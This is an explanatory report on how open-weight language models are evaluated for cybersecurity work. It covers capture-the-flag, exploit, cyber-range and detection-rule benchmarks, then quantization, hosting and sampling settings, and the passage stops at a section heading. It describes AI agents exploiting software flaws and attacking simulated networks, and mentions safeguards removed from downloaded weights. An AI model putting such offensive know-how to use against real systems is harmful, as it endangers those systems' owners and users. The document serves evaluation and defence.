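# Evaluating open-weight language models for security research: methods, token budgets and comparisons between models

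## Open-weight models and the tasks used to test them

An open-weight language model is one whose developer has published its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Two examples from 2026 are GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Users can reach a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only through interfaces that its developer controls. Evaluators test both kinds on security tasks such as finding a flaw in source code, building an input that triggers a known bug, moving through a simulated company network, and writing a rule that detects an intrusion. Governments want to know how soon open-weight models, which can't be withdrawn once released, will match the skills of the best closed models. Security teams mostly want to know whether a model they can run themselves is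 good enough for their work.

Models read and write text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A model's context window is the most text it can take in at one call. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used closed models whose smallest window was 200,000 tokens, and allowed up to 100 million tokens for a single attempt at their longest task. An attempt that long overflows the window many times, so the program that calls the model has to drop or summarise earlier text.

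Many large open-weight models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and a small routing component that picks a few of them to process each token. The parameters used for any one token are called the active parameters. A dense model, such as Qwen3 32B, uses all its parameters for every token. Fort's essay *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, from the security company AISLE, lists DeepSeek R1 at 671 billion parameters with 37 billion active, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b at 20 billion with 3.6 billion active. The active count largely determines how much arithmetic each token requires. Memory use depends on the total count, though the operator can reduce it by quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits.

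*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several practical advantages of running a model oneself. A firm can host the model privately and send no data to the provider, which matters when the data are unreleased source code or the logs of a breach. The provider cannot change or retire the model, so a researcher can repeat a measurement on the same system a year later. The user pays only for computing, and the price can be very low. AISI put the price of a 100-million-token attempt on a simulated network at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

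Refusals are another reason to use open-weight models. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested models on a set of hacking puzzles. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts, while the open-weight DeepSeek v4 Flash refused none. Open weights also worry AISI, because users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model and its developer can neither monitor the copies nor withdraw them.

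### One run from start to finish

In most of these tests the model works as an agent, repeatedly issuing a command, reading the result and choosing what to do next. A program called the harness supplies the tools, keeps the history and determines when the run ends.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) describes one such run in enough detail to follow. The task comes from a capture-the-flag competition (CTF), in which players solve security puzzles to recover a hidden string called the flag. The prompt gives the goal, capturing the flag on a small web server, and lists the eight files that come with the task. Those files are copies of the site's code, with a dummy flag in place of the real one, which is on the server.

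The model replies with some reflection, a plan, a log of what it has done so far and one shell command, such as one that prints a file. The harness runs the command inside an isolated Linux container and returns the output, and the model writes its next reply. After a few rounds, an agent that is doing well has found a username and password in one file and, in another, a type-checking mistake that lets a visitor past the one-time-password check. It then sends the server a request that uses both. If the request works, the server's response contains the flag, the agent submits it, and a program compares it with the answer key. The score is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

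Small decisions by the evaluator affect how these tests run. Zhang and colleagues stopped a run after 15 rounds, and their harness showed the model only the original prompt and the last three rounds, so older information remained available only if the model had copied it into its log. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) notes that a model can also stop by itself, answering without a tool call to say that it has finished or that further progress is infeasible, and that the evaluator has to decide whether the harness accepts this or tells the model to continue.

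### Isolated code

In the simplest security test, the evaluator pastes a function into a single prompt and asks whether it is vulnerable. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) surveyed five years of papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection and found that nine in ten framed the problem this way. It also found that the function alone almost never contains enough information to answer the question, because whether the code is dangerous depends on how the rest of the program calls it.

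The usual score, F1, makes the problem worse. It combines precision (the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable) with recall (the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags). On a set that is half vulnerable and half safe, a model that flags every function has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, even though it hasn't distinguished vulnerable functions from safe ones.

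Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, measured how much flag rate affects scores by testing models on pairs of functions. Each pair contains a vulnerable function and its fixed version, and a model gets credit only if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the fixed one. A guesser that flags each function with probability *p* will get *p*(1 − *p*) of the pairs right and an equal share backwards, clearing the vulnerable version and flagging the fixed one. Subtracting the backwards share from the correct share gives a corrected score, which is zero for any guesser, whatever its flag rate. On their largest set, GPT-5.2 had the best F1 of the seven models they accessed through APIs, at 0.67, but it got only 11% of pairs right because it flagged both versions 82% of the time. For 37 of the 68 models they tested, the corrected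 score was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Fort's essay has the same problem on a smaller scale. Fort took the function containing a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic's restricted model Mythos Preview had found, added some context, and gave it to eight models. All eight spotted the bug, including one with 3.6 billion active parameters. Then a reader pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability in the patched function. Fort tested a group of models three times on each version, and of the six with published results, only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. Three of the six called the patched code vulnerable in every run. AISLE builds a security product that can use any model, so it has an interest in claiming that small models are good enough, but Fort acknowledges that the tests are not the same as finding a flaw from scratch. Someone had already picked the function out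 of an operating system's code, and that search is a large part of the job.

### Capture-the-flag suites

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the agent has to do at least some of the searching itself. Cybench has 40 tasks from four competitions, covering cryptography, web security, reverse engineering, forensics, exploitation and a miscellaneous category. It measures a task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

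Two government bodies keep their own test suites. One, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses CTF-Archive-Diamond, which draws on 285 difficult challenges from a training platform at Arizona State University. CAISI does not always run the whole set. For example, it estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's score from a subset of the tasks.

AISI's suite has 96 narrow tasks at four levels, defined by who could typically solve them: a technical non-expert, an apprentice (one to three years of security experience), a practitioner (three to ten years) or an expert (more than ten). To compare new models with old ones, AISI uses 70 of these tasks, with 18 at the non-expert level, 25 at apprentice, 19 at practitioner and 8 at expert. Each expert task therefore accounts for an eighth of the expert score, so small differences at that level deserve little weight.

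Pass-or-fail scoring suits CTFs because checking a string needs no judgement. But an agent that never understood the task gets the same zero as one that was a single request away from solving it. Zhang and colleagues therefore broke their tasks into subtasks, each a question with a short answer. The web-server puzzle has five, starting with which file holds the credentials and ending with the flag. In an example run, GPT-4o got four of them right, for a score of 0.8.

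Counting partial credit can change how the models rank. In the original 2024 results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved more whole tasks without guidance than OpenAI's o1-preview (17.5% against 10%), but o1-preview did better on the subtasks (46.8% against 43.9%). Subtask questions also give hints. For example, "which file contains the bug?" reveals that there is a bug, and a correct answer gives its rough location.

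Studies can report scores on the same benchmark but run it under different rules. For Cybench, Zhang and colleagues allowed one submission per task, while Kassianik and colleagues ran 39 of the tasks, allowed three submissions for each, and averaged the results of three independent passes.

Capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles are self-contained and have planted solutions, and most test one skill at a time. *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark from Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, is based on the observation that models often handle individual tasks well but fail when they must put them in order or recover from their own mistakes. A high CTF score is good evidence of skill at individual tasks.

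### Known flaws in real software

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 1,507 flaws in 188 open-source projects, taken from the records of OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated bug-finding service. The agent receives the code from before the fix and a short description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it.

To score an attempt, the harness runs the input on the old version of the program and on the repaired one, both compiled with extra checks that force a crash on a memory error. The attempt succeeds if the old version crashes and the repaired one does not. This requires no human or model judge, and a crash elsewhere in the program usually doesn't count because it also occurs in the repaired version.

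CyberGym has four levels of help, and a percentage score is hard to interpret without knowing which level was used. At level 0, the agent gets only the code and may look for any flaw. Level 1, the standard setting, adds a description of the flaw. Level 2 adds a record of where the program crashed, and level 3 adds the fix.

The benchmark counts an input as a failure if it also crashes the repaired program, even when the crash reveals a real flaw. Some agents trying to reproduce one bug produced such inputs, which Wang and colleagues traced to 17 incomplete fixes and 10 previously unknown vulnerabilities.

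CyberGym covers only memory errors, mostly in C and C++, and its standard task begins after someone has already found the flaw. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to the full sequence of finding a flaw, proving it exists and patching it, with 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects.

Crashing a program also falls far short of controlling it. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far an agent can get from one to the other, using 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly in Chrome. The agent gets the vulnerable version and the patch, and its score depends on how far it progresses through 16 increasingly advanced capabilities, called flags.

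| Tier | Flags | What the submitted code must do |
|---|---|---|
| 5, coverage | 2 | Reach the function and the lines that the patch changed |
| 4, triggering | 3 | Make the vulnerable version misbehave where the fixed one does not |
| 3, engine-specific | 4 | Gain controlled access to memory inside V8's sandbox, a fenced-off region |
| 2, general | 5 | Locate, read and write memory outside the sandbox |
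| 1, control | 2 | Redirect the program, then run code of the attacker's choosing |

The grader runs three rounds, each with a new random challenge. A submission must pass all three to earn an upper-tier flag, so an agent cannot earn one by claiming success or by hard-coding a value that worked once. Agents can submit any number of times and keep every flag they earn.

Lee and Brumley give each model three runs per vulnerability, pool the flags, and count the vulnerabilities on which the model reached each tier. CAISI, in its own version of the test, reports only the percentage of all available flags, which doesn't show how often a model reached each tier. When UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested the open-weight Kimi K3, it captured 32% of the flags but did not reach the top tier, arbitrary code execution, on any of the 41 vulnerabilities. The most capable models reached that tier on about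 20.

Like CyberGym's level 3, ExploitBench starts from a published fix, so it does not test whether a model can find new flaws. In *SoK*, a survey of AI in vulnerability research, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that benchmark scores do not show what a system has achieved on real software or how much of the work a human did. They treat discovering a flaw, validating it, patching it and checking the patch as four separate abilities, and rate the evidence for each.

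### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network in which the agent has to complete a chain of attack steps, each depending on those before it. The best known in this literature is "The Last Ones", which AISI built to resemble a company network. It has 32 steps across four subnets and about 20 machines, and the agent starts with a foothold inside the network. The score is the number of steps completed, usually averaged over ten runs.

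Some steps take much longer than others, so an agent that has completed half of them may still have most of the work left. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the best run completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. AISI estimated that those 22 steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole range, or 43%. In a later post, AISI put the total at about 20 hours.

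It is also hard to tell why an agent stalls. AISI points out that the record of a run does not show whether the model lacks the skill for a particular step or has lost track of a long plan.

The larger gap is between the range and a real company's network. The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive tools, agents are not penalized for actions that would set off alarms, and the designers built in a route to the goal. UK AISI / CAISI therefore read a complete run as evidence that a model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has been given access. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests of offensive skill need to include active defenders, and until ranges commonly do, their results will provide very little evidence about stealth.

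### Defensive work

Defenders spend much of their time working with logs. Companies collect logs from their computers, cloud services and login systems in a central store, and use detection rules to search it for signs of an attack. *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built at Microsoft, tests whether an agent can write such rules. The team based its attacks on 37 public reports and detection references, carried them out on real machines in an isolated cloud account, and kept the logs, including ordinary background activity. The agent has to find the relevant report, work out which logs would show the attack, query them and submit a rule. The standard set has 50 tasks.

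Its reward is a weighted sum over five checkpoints. Finding the right report counts for 12.5%, naming the attacker's techniques for 7.5%, identifying the right log tables for 10%, running at least two successful queries for 5%, and the final detection for 65%. An agent could therefore score 35% without producing a usable detection.

Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* that an agent which runs out of its 70 permitted messages before submitting gets zero on every checkpoint, including those it had already passed. They also object that most checkpoint scores record what an agent did or mentioned along the way, whereas a security team would care about what it submitted. Each log source covers only one to three days, which is too short to show how many false alarms a rule would raise over a year.

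Another defensive test is Boss of the SOC (BOTS) version 1, a 2017 competition by the software company Splunk (a SOC is a security operations centre). Players use recorded logs to investigate a defaced website and a ransomware infection. Kassianik and colleagues turned it into an agent benchmark with 31 questions worth 10,300 points. A wrong answer reveals a hint, which reduces the points for a later correct answer. For 23 of the questions, they supplied context from earlier ones, so the benchmark tests continuing an investigation more than starting one. The questions and answers have been public for years and may be in a model's training data.

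### Three questions an evaluation can answer

A score on any of these tasks can be used to answer one of three questions, and reports do not always make clear which one.

One question is what a model can do at best. This matters to a government worried about misuse, because an attacker can retry many times and needs only one success. Measuring it requires generous limits. McFadyen and colleagues set budgets ten to a thousand times larger than the usual defaults, because a model may fail only because it ran out of budget. It also requires several tries. Lee and Brumley pool three runs, which would raise an agent's chance of success from 20% to about 49% if the runs are independent. Obstacles that are not part of the model should also be removed, which is why CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) measured the capabilities of closed models with their system-level safeguards switched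 off. The best result can be far from the typical one. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average but completed the entire network in one run out of ten.

An evaluation can also measure what a model does in ordinary use, with the filters, limits and usual behavior that a customer encounters. CAISI measures this separately by testing safeguards on the public versions of closed models. Kassianik and colleagues counted refusals as failures, so Claude Fable 5 got 0% on Cybench. That score accurately reflects what a customer received but, as they say, is not evidence that the model lacked the ability. Ordinary use is harder to define for an open-weight model because each host runs it differently. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran the model on its own machines, and it warns that the same model may give different results behind a commercial interface.

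Evaluations can also help a team choose a model for a particular job, where peak ability matters less than what the team gets for its money under its actual constraints. Kassianik and colleagues capped spending, at $2.10 per attempt in most of their runs, and reported the cost of each solved task alongside the success rate. Garg and colleagues compared 26 models on CTI-REALM and found that none led at every stage. Grok-4.6, for example, scored higher than Claude Opus 5 on the accuracy of its detection queries (0.68 to 0.50) but lower on finding the right report (0.57 to 0.96). They recommend using the best model for each stage instead of looking for one that is best overall.

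## Running the model: numerical precision, hosting and sampling settings

Two teams can run the same test on the same open-weight model and get different scores. The download contains the parameters and some instructions for using them, but whoever runs the model still has to decide how precisely to store the parameters, which software will do the arithmetic, how to format the prompt and how to pick each token. The developer of a closed model makes most of these decisions for its users, while each host of an open-weight model makes its own, and some don't publish them.

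The resulting differences can be large enough to change the order of models in a ranking. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) tested 19 commercial endpoints for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B. Accuracy ranged from 41.5% to 51.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, and from 80.5% to 86.2% on a set of short programming tasks.

### How quantization works

Developers commonly publish a model's parameters, or weights, at 16 bits each, often in a format called BF16. Quantization replaces each weight with a small whole number and keeps one shared multiplier, the scale, from which the server can rebuild an approximate value. In the simplest scheme, for a group of weights *w* stored with *b* bits each, the scale is

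*s* = max|*w*| / (2^(*b*−1) − 1)

At 4 bits the denominator is 2³ − 1 = 7. If four weights are 0.70, −0.33, 0.12 and 0.02, the largest is 0.70, so the scale is 0.70 / 7 = 0.10. Dividing each weight by the scale gives 7, −3.3, 1.2 and 0.2, which round to 7, −3, 1 and 0. The file stores these rounded numbers. Multiplying them by the scale gives 0.7, −0.3, 0.1 and 0, so the largest weight is unchanged and the smallest becomes 0. At 8 bits the denominator is 127, and the same weights come back as 0.700, −0.331, 0.121 and 0.022.

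A single very large weight can make the rest of its group much less accurate. If a fifth weight of 7.0 joined the group, the scale would rise to 1.0, and the original four would come back as 1, 0, 0 and 0. Practical methods therefore give each small group of weights its own scale. Even so, two 4-bit copies of the same model can differ widely in quality, depending on how the weights were rounded. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) compared several rounding methods, using groups of 128 weights. At 16 bits, the small model Qwen3-4B answered 23 of the 30 AIME questions correctly. After plain rounding to 4 bits, as in the example above, it answered 15. With AWQ, which adjusts the weights before rounding according to how strongly typical inputs use them, it answered 24.

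The main benefit of quantization is that it saves memory. A model with 35 billion parameters, such as Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B, needs 70 GB at 16 bits (35 billion × 2 bytes), 35 GB at 8 bits and 17.5 GB at 4 bits. Its low active parameter count, about 3 billion, doesn't reduce these figures. Quantized files are somewhat larger than this, because the scales take up space and some layers usually stay at 16 bits. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026), 4-bit quantization shrank the models by a factor of about 3.4, which would put a 35-billion-parameter model at roughly 21 GB.

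Several labels are easy to confuse. INT4 means evenly spaced whole numbers, as in the example. FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point format. It uses some of its bits for an exponent, so its steps are finer near zero and coarser for large values. NF4 has 16 levels spaced to suit weights that follow a bell curve. GGUF is a file type, popular for running models on personal computers, that can hold weights at many precisions, so "we used the GGUF version" does not specify the precision. Labels such as W4A16 give the number of bits for the weights and then for the activations, the intermediate values the model computes as it processes text.

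Most quantized models are converted from a finished 16-bit model. A developer can also imitate low-precision arithmetic during training so that the weights adapt to it. This takes more compute, but Lian and colleagues found it more promising than changing prompts or sampling for limiting the damage from quantization. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this for its open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking. According to *Kimi K2 Thinking Outperforms Proprietary Models*, the training steps used low-precision arithmetic while the weights stayed at full precision, which made the later quantization more accurate. A good result for a 4-bit model trained this way is weak evidence that a 4-bit copy someone else converted after training will perform well.

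A host can also quantize the KV cache, the intermediate results (keys and values) that a model saves for every token it has read so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows in proportion to the text and can take up much of the server's memory during a long agent run. *KVarN* (2026) describes how errors from a quantized cache accumulate over long outputs. The damage varies by model. *KVLinC* (2025) reports that storing the cache at about 2.5 bits per value lowered the average score on long-document tasks from 40.4 to 39.4 for one 3-billion-parameter model and from 31.4 to 28.0 for another.

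*UltraQuant* (Chakrabarti, Limpus and colleagues, 2026) tested cache quantization on full agent runs, using 100 tasks that involved fixing a reported problem in a software project. MiniMax M2.5 solved 62 with a 16-bit cache, 62 with an 8-bit cache, and 61 and 59 with two 4-bit methods. Qwen3-235B solved 28 with the 16-bit cache, 21 with the 8-bit cache, and 27 and 24 with the 4-bit methods. An 8-bit cache should not do worse than both 4-bit ones, so chance differences on 100 tasks are probably as large as the effect of quantization. The clearest loss came on a test of finding facts hidden in long texts, where MiniMax fell from 74.0 to 67.1 with a 4-bit cache. Its scores on short science and mathematics questions changed by less than two points. Most of the team works at AMD, and the method is designed for AMD chips.

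### CAISI's setup and its checks

CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 is a useful example of how to make these choices. CAISI ran the FP8 version on its own servers instead of the 16-bit one because Z.ai seems to serve FP8 to its customers, judging by a listing on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many hosts. It followed Z.ai's recommendations for context length, output limit, temperature, system prompt and amount of reasoning.

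CAISI then reproduced two scores that Z.ai had published, on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions) and AIME 2026, to rule out configuration errors and confirm that quantization had not significantly degraded the model. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it reproduced only the GPQA-Diamond score.

Such checks catch faults. GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics benchmarks were 5–10% lower when CAISI left out a short prompt from Z.ai that specifies the answer format. But a GPQA question needs only one reply, and small losses compound over an attempt on a simulated network, which can take hundreds of steps. If each step succeeded 99% of the time and any failed step ended the run, an agent would complete a 100-step task with probability 0.99^100 = 0.37. If quantization lowered the success rate per step to 98%, that probability would fall to 0.98^100 = 0.13.

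A short test would probably miss a drop from 99% to 98%. With 200 questions per version, that one-point gap is smaller than its standard error of about 1.2 points. It would take roughly 1,200 questions per version for the gap to reach twice its standard error. CAISI's own GPQA-Diamond score for GLM-5.2 was 91.4%, plus or minus 2.0.

The calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that an agent never recovers from an error. Agents read error messages and try again. If they recovered from half of their errors, the two probabilities would be 0.61 and 0.37, still a difference of 24 points. How much quantization hurts a long run depends on how many extra errors it causes and how often the agent recovers, and matching a published GPQA score doesn't measure either.

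### Measured effects of quantization

There is little direct evidence on how lower precision affects models' performance on security tasks. *AQUA-LLM* (Gungor, Sood and colleagues, 2025) tested six small models on multiple-choice security questions, first at 16 bits and then in 4-bit NF4. Average accuracy fell from about 70% to about 67%, a difference of three questions on its 100-question tests. The share of malicious prompts that drew a harmful answer rose from 52% to 78%. That looks much more serious, but GPT-3.5 judged the answers and also generated the prompts separately for each configuration, so some of the increase may come from the prompts.

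*Secure or Suspect?* (2025) examined shell commands that models wrote to install software packages. Models quantized to 8 bits did about as well as the originals. At 4 bits, they invented packages more often, and more of the real packages they named had known vulnerabilities.

No published experiment appears to have compared the same model at different precisions on a cyber range, ExploitBench or any other long security task. The closest evidence comes from studies of coding agents, customer-service agents and long documents.

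Mehboob and colleagues tested coding agents built on four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The agents attempted a set of 115 competition problems three times and could run their code up to five times per problem. None of the 4-bit versions did significantly worse than the original. The largest drop was for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which solved 48 attempts (13.9%) in its original version and 37 (10.7%) in its 4-bit version. Since even a drop of nearly a quarter was not significant, the experiment was too small to rule out a loss that would matter in practice.

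The agents also behaved differently after quantization, even where their scores barely changed. At 16 bits, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved problems 17 times without running its code and 10 times after running it. With AWQ, it never solved a problem without running its code and did so 25 times after running it. Devstral instead tried its tool less often under one 4-bit method, on 21% of problems, down from 42%.

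*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative study for long agent runs. Its agents handled requests from a simulated customer, with 456 runs for each model and precision. On the telecom tasks, Gemma-4-31B scored 66.7% at 16 bits and 65.4% at 4 bits, a difference no larger than the 1.5-point shift in the average when a run was repeated. Yet the share of its tool calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. Nearly all of these calls named real tools that only the customer could use, a mistake the 16-bit model also made, but less often.

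The final score barely changed because the benchmark allows ten failed calls before it ends a run, and the agent recovered from 55% of failures at both precisions. Jang and colleagues projected from the logs that, with only two failures allowed, the gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit scores would have grown from 1.3 points to 16.7. Agents might behave differently if that limit were actually enforced, and the projection covers only one model on one set of tasks. Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B made such errors in only 0.04% of calls at 16 bits and 0.26% at 4 bits, and its score fell from 98.2% to 96.3%.

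Many security tasks resemble the lenient version of this test, since an agent that mistypes a shell command loses only a little time. Others are stricter. Cybench's original rules allowed an agent only one answer, and a wrong action on a real network might crash the target or lock an account. A quantized model that does well on lenient tasks could still do badly on strict ones.

Two other studies suggest that recovery is hard to measure with a single figure. Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, injected temporary tool failures into twenty tasks and compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of two small models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the result ranged from a 35-point advantage for the 8-bit version to a 50-point advantage for the 4-bit version, depending on which of five prompts was used. *SteerDistill* (2026) examined the points where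 a quantized agent departed from a successful full-precision run. Retrying without guidance produced a correct action at only 9.6% of them. That is much lower than Jang's 55%, but the two figures measure different things. A failed call returns an error message, whereas an agent that has overlooked a requirement may get no warning.

Eight-bit weights seem much less likely than 4-bit ones to hurt performance. Jang and colleagues found no significant drop in score for any model at FP8. *Towards Efficient Agents* (2025), however, reports that 8-bit quantization lowered an agent's success rate and caused 3.5 times as many retries. The time spent generating text fell from 45 to 30 seconds, but the time spent recovering from errors rose from 5 to 55 seconds. That study's method also rounded the activations to 8 bits, while Jang and colleagues left them at 16, which may explain part of the disagreement.

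Long inputs are a particular concern because a security agent may need a username or an address that it saw tens of thousands of tokens earlier. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested five models on tasks that included inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Across all tasks, 8-bit versions lost less than one point on average and 4-bit versions lost between 1.8 and 6.9, depending on the method. The losses in finding facts grew with input length. Llama-3.1 70B in NF4 lost the most, dropping 59 points on finding facts in texts in many languages, while the similarly sized Qwen-2.5 72B gained 0.6 points with the same method. These models date from 2024 and newer ones may lose less, but the contrast is a strong reason to test each model separately.

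Quantization can also make a model write more. Lian and colleagues counted the reasoning tokens that models generated before answering. The table gives their results for Qwen3-30B, averaged over six reasoning benchmarks.

| Version | Average accuracy | Change in reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 74.8% | – |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 74.6% | +3.7% |
| 4-bit, HQQ | 77.3% | +3.9% |
| 4-bit, AWQ | 74.1% | +14.4% |
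| 4-bit, plain rounding | 75.6% | +43.0% |
| 3-bit, GPTQ | 74.7% | +19.0% |
| 3-bit, AWQ | 68.4% | +32.8% |
| 3-bit, HQQ | 64.4% | +60.1% |

Plain rounding to 4 bits can make a model use more tokens without an apparent loss of accuracy. If a model needs 43% more tokens for the same reasoning, a fixed token budget will cover only about 70% as much of it. The extra tokens can also cancel the speed gained from lower precision. On one benchmark, the smaller Qwen3-4B took 285 seconds at 16 bits and 292 seconds at 4 bits. *SteerDistill* reports a similar pattern for agents, with successful runs averaging 3,900 output tokens at 16 bits and between 4,100 and 5,200 under standard quantization methods.

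These results make 8-bit weights a reasonable default for a security evaluation. A 4-bit model needs to be tested on the kind of task in question, because it may perform poorly even if the original version, or another model quantized with the same method, scored well.

### Differences between hosts

Many evaluators pay a provider to run the model rather than running it themselves. This is cheaper and quicker, but it adds causes of variation that the evaluator may not be able to see.

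Endpoints serving the same model can differ in numerical precision. Gao and colleagues compared 13 endpoints that served gpt-oss-120B at full precision with six labelled, for example, "FP8" or "Turbo". The six scored 9.0 points lower on AIME 2025 and 5.5 points lower on another mathematics test. These drops are far larger than those Mekala and colleagues found with 8-bit weights under controlled conditions, so the faster services may differ in other ways too. The AIME figures also warrant some caution, because 9 points is less than three questions and Gao and colleagues' paper gives the gap between the best and worst endpoints as 9.5 points in one place and 12.5 in another.

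Their method of detecting such changes is useful whatever the cause. They send each endpoint the same 1,024 prompts and compare the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens with those from a trusted reference. On a scale where 100 means identical, full-precision endpoints averaged 99.7 and the faster ones 92.1. An evaluator could repeat a similar check during a study to see whether a provider had changed something.

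Price is a poor guide to these differences. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that most providers charge close to a model's official price but vary widely in speed. Providers also offer different variants and context windows under the same model name. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the longest input an endpoint could handle reliably ranged from 90,000 to 130,000 tokens.

For agents, formatting errors can do more damage than lost numerical precision. A chat template is the pattern of special markers that separates instructions, user messages and tool results in a model's input. If a host's template differs from the one used in training, the model receives input in an unfamiliar format. To use a tool, the model writes a request as text, which software called a parser turns into a command. If the parser fails, the agent does nothing, and the log may look as though the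 model never requested the tool.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post from the makers of a widely used program for serving models, describes such a case. On Moonshot AI's own service, the open-weight Kimi K2 made 1,286 tool calls in response to 4,000 test requests, and every call had the correct format. When the post's author first ran the same model on vLLM, the results were, in the author's word, "broken". Other studies contain smaller examples. Lian and colleagues recorded a score of zero for the model Phi-4 on a coding benchmark and traced it to a formatting mismatch. In Mehboob and colleagues' tests, Devstral tried to use its tool on 42% of problems but made a valid call on only 8.7%.

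Moonshot AI says in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* that Kimi K2 performs inconsistently across vendors, and it has published a test for them. The test replays a fixed set of prompts and compares the model's tool calls and reasons for stopping with those from Moonshot's own service (EvalScope, *K2-Vendor-Verifier*). A later version, described in Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, adds a full coding-agent test and AIME 2025, which requires long outputs and so catches cache bugs and quantization damage that short benchmarks miss. Moonshot sells access to its own models and benefits when rival hosts look unreliable, but its choice of tests is sound. By that standard, CAISI's check of GLM-5.2, which included AIME, was stronger than its check of DeepSeek V4 Pro, though neither included an agent task.

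For models from companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic, Kassianik and colleagues used OpenRouter with one main provider and two fallbacks. If the main provider fails in the middle of a run, a fallback can finish it, possibly at another precision or with another parser. Requests can also fail. MiniMax M3 lost 6 of its 117 Cybench attempts to timeouts and other provider errors, which counted as failures. Its score was 76.5%, and leaving those attempts out would raise it to about 81%. Counting them is right when measuring the service a customer gets, but an evaluator who wants to know what the model can do should repeat them.

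### Temperature, reasoning and output limits

At each step a model assigns a score to every possible next token, and the server converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick a token. The temperature, *T*, controls how strongly the choice favors high scores. The probability of a token with score *z* is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*). If two tokens have scores that differ by 1, the higher-scoring one gets 73% of their combined probability at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. At a temperature of 0 the server always picks the top token. A second setting, top-p, discards the least likely tokens before the choice. At 0.9, the server keeps only the most likely tokens that together account for 90% of the probability.

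Evaluators use different temperatures. Lian and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to remove chance from the comparison, as did Mekala and colleagues, while Mehboob and colleagues used 0.6. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026), a study of security flaws in generated code, used 0.8 for every model except GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, which accept only a temperature of 1. Identical settings are therefore not always possible, and they may be unfair because developers recommend different values for different models. Following each open-weight developer's advice, as CAISI does, seems better.

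A temperature of 0 doesn't make runs fully repeatable. Servers process many requests together, and the grouping changes the order of some additions, which slightly changes the results. Early in a long run, one different token can change the agent's later actions. A temperature of 0 is also a poor choice for estimating what an attacker could achieve with many attempts, since most of the attempts would be nearly the same. De Moura and colleagues drew 100 samples per task, which let them estimate both how often a model succeeds on one attempt and the chance of at least one success in 50.

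Many recent models let the user choose how much reasoning to do before answering. CAISI states the level for each model in its DeepSeek report, with GPT-5.5 at "xhigh" and DeepSeek V4 Pro at "max". Higher settings do not always help. When Kassianik and colleagues raised GPT-5.5 from its default to high effort on the Splunk investigation, its score rose from 81.0% to 81.4% and the total cost from $56 to $65. Evaluators also choose whether an agent sees its earlier reasoning again at each new step. CAISI followed the developers' advice on this as well.

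An output limit that suited older models can cut off a reasoning model before it answers. De Moura and colleagues raised the limit in the benchmark they used from 2,048 tokens per reply to 65,536 for most models, because reasoning uses up tokens before any code appears. In Lian and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-30B averaged about 18,600 reasoning tokens per AIME question, and about 23,600 after plain rounding to 4 bits. With a tight limit, a quantized model would be marked wrong more often because its longer reasoning ran out of tokens.

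### What to record

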